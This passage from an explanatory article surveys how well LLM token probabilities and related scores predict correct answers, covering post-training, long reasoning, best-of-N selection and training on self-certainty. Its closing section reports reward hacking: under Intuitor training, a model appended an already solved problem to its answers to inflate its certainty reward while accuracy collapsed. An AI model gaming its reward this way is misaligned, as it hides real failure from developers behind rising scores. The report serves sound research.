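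Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition too. They trained a small add-on for each of five base Qwen models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. Where the add-on predicted this accurately, the model was also well calibrated. The test doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so one could use it to predict poor calibration before marking any answers.

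The explanation also depends on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a popular error may have a high total probability.

### What post-training and reasoning change

The argument doesn't cover most models people use, because developers post-train them. Wagner and Abend argue that reinforcement learning rewards a model for always giving its best guess, however likely that guess is to be right. The theory doesn't rule out a calibrated post-trained model, but there is no longer a reason to expect one.

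In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second was trained on examples of good responses, which still rewards predicting text. The third was trained further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to teach the model to favour the preferred one. The first two were fairly well calibrated when they answered in a sentence, but the third was much worse. This suggests that the kind of post-training matters, and that following instructions doesn't in itself ruin calibration.

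Even a base model can become miscalibrated when it answers step by step. It often can't predict its answer before it starts reasoning, so it can't adjust its first tokens in the way the argument requires. Base models that were calibrated when they answered maths problems without reasoning became miscalibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first.

### Why calibration over meanings doesn't carry over to the average

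Even a base model that is perfectly calibrated over meanings can have a badly calibrated average token probability. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a total probability of 0.90, so if it is calibrated, it should be right on about 90% of the questions where it gives its answer that probability. But the average token probability ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the phrasing.

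The average can also overstate the chance of being right. In the earlier dilution example, a 50-token response had an average of 0.97 even though one doubtful name had a probability of 0.2. If the model would use the same wording whatever name it gave, its confidence in that name is about 0.2, and a calibrated model would be right about a fifth of the time.

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, and a single response gives the probability of only one. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the sum from 50 samples per question, and acknowledge that needing this many samples limits practical use.

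### Answers that consist of one token

Multiple-choice questions remove most of these difficulties. If the model has to answer with a single letter, each option has only one wording, and the average token probability is the probability of that letter. Nakkiran and colleagues report that base models are often calibrated on such questions, and earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated on them.

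*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* tested 15 chat models and found that their probabilities for the chosen option were consistently miscalibrated. Averaging can't be the cause, since the score comes from one token. Post-training is a more likely cause, but the study didn't compare the chat models with their base versions.

In the models that did well on the questions, the same probabilities still tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The more accurate a model was, the better its probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. The researchers therefore expect better models to separate right answers from wrong ones more reliably without being better calibrated, at least under current post-training methods.

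A chat model's score of 0.9 can be useful even though it doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. The researchers used a small number of graded answers to choose a threshold and let the models decline to answer whenever the probability was below it. This improved the results without anyone needing to know how likely an answer at the threshold was to be right.

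## What the average measures over long reasoning

A multiple-choice letter is a single token, so there is nothing to average, whereas reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before a short answer. Most of these tokens copy a number from the line above, carry out routine algebra or state the next step, and the model gives them high probabilities whether the solution is right or wrong.

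Scoring only the answer helped on many short tasks but is of little use for long reasoning. Once a model has written "so x = 12", it will almost certainly give 12 as its final answer, whether or not its reasoning is correct.

The model is uncertain earlier, where the solution could have gone another way. In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for such points by making small random changes to a model's weights and measuring the resulting token entropy. In one school maths problem, two delivery workers earn $9,600 and $7,200, and the task is to find the difference. Llama 3.2 1B wrote "7200 − 9600", and its uncertainty rose sharply at this reversal and again at the minus sign in its answer. In another problem, it skipped a step and halved 45 when it should have halved an age of 52, and it was uncertain at the token "45".

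These are selected examples, but in both, the mistake takes up too few tokens of a long solution to move the average much. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) therefore averages only the least probable tenth of the tokens, on the grounds that many high-probability tokens are generic.

### A score near 0.95 for everything

In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed the average token probability of step-by-step solutions from eight post-trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, and from three contests, the hardest of which were the two AIME papers. The mean ECE was 0.424. The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, and its last column is an estimate, explained below.

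| Problems | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Likely ECE on all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

The ECE hardly changes while the accuracy falls from 76% to 9% because Li and colleagues computed it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, up to 500 of each. Accuracy in the scored sample is therefore always 50%, and an ECE of 0.45 means that the average token probability was about 0.95 on every set. The last column is that mean score minus the real accuracy. These estimates are rough, partly because the real accuracy also counts solutions that never reached an answer, which the sample leaves out. They suggest that, in practice, the score is moderately overconfident on MATH-500 and almost meaningless as a probability on AIME.

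Li and colleagues propose counting the tokens on which two models disagree, a method they call Divergent Token Confidence. A smaller model from the same family reads the finished solution. At each position, the method compares the two models' next-token distributions, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

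Here $H$ is the entropy. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no tokens. If one model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.1, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.53. This just exceeds the threshold of 0.50 that the researchers set for Qwen2.5 models, so the token counts as divergent. A solution with $m$ divergent tokens scores $0.95 - 0.09m$, and one with ten or more scores 0.05.

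This count had a mean ECE of 0.130, far below the average token probability's 0.424. But the sample has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which lowers the ECE of any score that spreads around 0.5. A constant score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers. The table gives the mean over the eight models. The combined score raises the average token probability to the power $m + 4$.

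| Problems | Average token probability | Count of divergent tokens | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The count ranked solutions better than the average did on the two easier sets and worse on the two AIME sets. Perhaps many solutions to hard problems have ten or more divergent tokens and so tie at the lowest score. The average holds some information about correctness, even though its values cluster near 0.95.

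### Replacing the probabilities with a constant

The idea of counting came from a test of an older method, UQAC. UQAC starts from the final answer, follows the model's attention back to the reasoning tokens the answer drew on, and multiplies their probabilities. The product depends on those probabilities and on how many tokens the method selects.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues kept the selected tokens but replaced every probability with the same constant, the model's mean score on the dataset. The score then depends only on the number of selected tokens. If the constant is 0.95, a solution with five selected tokens scores 0.77 and one with 20 scores 0.36. For the Qwen2.5 models, this generally gave a lower ECE than the real probabilities did. Replacing the probabilities with each solution's own average token probability also helped. Over all eight models, this gave an ECE of 0.236,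 against 0.308 for the original, and an AUROC of 0.667, against 0.616.

So UQAC's better calibration than a plain average didn't come from the probabilities of the tokens it selected. The test is weaker evidence that the number of selected tokens is informative, again because the sample was balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. Raising 0.95 to a power of 13 or 14 gives about 0.5, so a method that selected roughly that many tokens from every solution would get a low ECE without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Both versions of UQAC also ranked solutions less well than the plain average, which had an AUROC of 0.727.

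Counting has the advantage that it can be used with models that don't return token probabilities, because two outside models can read the solution instead. Li and colleagues tried this on contest problems solved by DeepSeek-V3.2, using two small Qwen models to read the solutions. DeepSeek's stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the count on the same solutions. Using the count to lower the stated confidence cut its ECE from 0.40 to 0.07 on balanced samples and left the AUROC unchanged. Counting still requires the full text of the reasoning, which a commercial provider may hide.

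### Why length alone predicts errors

Over long reasoning, the number of tokens can be better evidence of a correct answer than the average token probability. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B solve three sets of maths problems with greedy decoding and compared scores with and without division by length. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
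| Log-probability, undivided | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| TokUR, undivided | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Dividing by length lowered the AUROC on all three sets, and brought it close to chance on the two harder ones, MATH500 and DeepScaleR. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with the AUROC falling from 0.81 to 0.55 on MATH500. TokUR, the method the paper proposes, adds up token entropies under the randomly changed weights. Most of its large lead over the mean log-probability comes from not dividing by length. Its lead over the undivided log-probability, which requires no extra computation, is 0.01 to 0.02.

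Long reasoning is a sign of difficulty because hard problems need more steps. Each step is another chance to go wrong. If a model gets 98% of its steps right, a ten-step solution is fully correct 82% of the time and a 50-step solution 36% of the time. A model that is stuck also tends to write more, since it checks its work, backtracks and tries other approaches.

On another set of maths problems, *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* found that longer solutions by Llama 3.1 8B tended to have a higher length-normalised likelihood. If longer solutions are also wrong more often, the average can rise with length while accuracy falls.

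As a confidence score, length gets much of its AUROC from separating easy problems from hard ones, so it should do worse when all the problems are equally hard. It would also stop working if a developer trained the model to reason more briefly. The relation between length and errors also depends on the task, as the earlier translation results showed.

The mean log-probability is also weak outside maths. On Qwen2.5 3B's answers to three kinds of logic puzzle, Zhang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

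### Choosing among several attempts

Comparing attempts at the same problem demands less of a confidence score. The attempts share the problem's difficulty and much of its wording. The score only has to rank them, so calibration hardly matters.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection* proposes a score for this purpose called self-certainty. At each position, it measures how far the model's distribution is from one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and it averages the result over the response:

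$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\frac{1}{p_{ij}} - \ln V\Bigr)$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of candidate $j$ at position $i$. If all candidates are equally likely, each $p_{ij}$ is $1/V$, so the two terms in the brackets cancel and the score is 0. In the three-word vocabulary from the Australia example, probabilities of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 give a score of about 0.1, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.0. Unlike average token probability, self-certainty doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. But it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which in practice means running an open model.

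The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each problem in the MATH test set from Llama 3.1 8B. Taking the first usable answer gave 49.1% accuracy, and taking the solution with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7%. A majority vote, which ignores probabilities, gave 63.4%. The best result, 64.1%, came from a weighted vote in which the solution ranked $r$ out of $N$ by self-certainty gets $(N - r + 1)^p$ votes. With $p = 1.2$, the most certain of 64 solutions gets 147 votes and the least certain gets one. The gain over a plain majority is small, and the best value of $p$ changes with the number of solutions. Self-certainty is more useful for writing code, where every program is different and so no majority exists. It beat greedy decoding on code for both models tested.

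Perplexity did worse at this task in the same paper. It tended to assign higher confidence to long solutions, and also to responses that repeated themselves and never reached an answer. Self-certainty was almost independent of length, but only because it is divided by $n$. When Zhang and colleagues left out the division, its AUROC on MATH500 fell from 0.71 to 0.24. Without the division, every token adds to the score, so the longest solutions, which are often wrong, get the highest scores. Reversing that score would give an AUROC of 0.76, the same as using length alone.

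Zhang and colleagues also got weaker results when they used self-certainty for voting. With 16 solutions per MATH500 problem from Llama 3.1 8B, voting with self-certainty was 44.0% accurate, compared with 50.9% for log-probability. With 512 solutions, the two were nearly equal, at 65.4% and 65.0%.

### Averages over windows of tokens

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, object that an average over a whole solution can hide a stretch where the reasoning broke down. They start from a confidence value for each token, computed from its $k$ most probable candidates:

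$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_i^{(j)}$$

Despite the minus sign, this value is higher when the model is more certain, because a near-certain first choice leaves very small probabilities for the others. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.50 and 0.40 give 0.80. The method then averages $C_i$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. A solution's score can be its lowest window average or the average over its last 2,048 tokens.

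For each problem, Fu and colleagues drew 512 solutions, kept the 10% with the highest scores and took a vote among them, weighted by score. The table shows the percentage accuracy on two mathematics contests, followed by the mean over all 23 combinations of model and test.

| Model and contest | Majority of all 512 | Whole-solution average | Lowest window | Last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
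| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| **Mean of 23** | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

When filtering improved accuracy, the whole-solution average did about as well as the window scores, but it lost more accuracy when filtering hurt. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, filtering by the whole-solution average lowered accuracy from 92.9% with majority voting to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model is most confident in a wrong answer. Keeping 90% of the solutions instead of 10% avoids most of the losses but also gives up most of the gains. Scores from the first tenth of each solution did not help filtering, which is consistent with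 the opening mostly restating the problem and sketching a plan.

Windows also let a program stop a bad solution early. The program first completes 16 solutions to set a threshold, then abandons any new one as soon as its current window falls below it. It stops generating solutions once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With the strict threshold, which corresponds to keeping a tenth of the solutions, the method used 44% to 85% fewer tokens in the main tests than a majority vote over 512 solutions. GPT-OSS-120B needed 49 million tokens for AIME 2025 instead of 323 million, and its accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. The largest accuracy gain in these tests was 7.8 points and the largest loss was 0.9, though the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 4.4 points on AIME 2025.

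Token probabilities account for only part of the reduction in tokens. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, abandoning low-confidence solutions cut the tokens by 30%. Also stopping once the answers agreed brought the total reduction to 67%.

### Training a model on its own certainty

If the solutions a model is more certain of are more often right, a developer could reward the model for certainty without using marked answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, with a method called Intuitor. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and training raises the probability of those with above-average self-certainty and lowers that of the rest.

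After training on 7,500 maths problems, Qwen2.5 3B improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, close to the 63.6% it reached when rewarded for correct answers. Its accuracy on a coding test rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while rewarding correct answers didn't improve it. The 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 9% to 53% on MATH500, but it initially answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of that gain probably came from learning to respond properly. Training also widened the gap in self-certainty between right and wrong solutions.

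However, the reward is easy to exploit. When Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model, the trained model began to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 training steps. This raised the average, and accuracy collapsed. Measuring self-certainty with the current version of the model prevented this in their run.

Later work found that the current version doesn't protect for long. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) ran Intuitor on three models, and all three improved early and then got worse. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on held-out maths problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several rewards that a model derives from its own output, including agreement with the majority of its answers, and reports the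 same rise and fall for all of them.

According to that paper, such training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. The model becomes more reliable on problems where that answer is right, but its errors become more fixed where it is wrong. Early gains therefore depend on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness.

The number of training problems also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. The paper explains that making an answer more likely on one problem during training can also make it more likely on others. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Collapse was also worse for base models with higher entropy.

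This seems to conflict with the stable run on 7,500 problems by Zhao and colleagues. They may have stopped before the decline. They also penalised the model for moving away from its original version, and found that the penalty had to be neither too weak nor too strong.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that rewards for self-certainty and for low entropy favour the same end state, in which the model gives one candidate nearly all the probability at every position. A model can reach this state without becoming more accurate, and its average token probability would then be close to 1 for every response, right or wrong.
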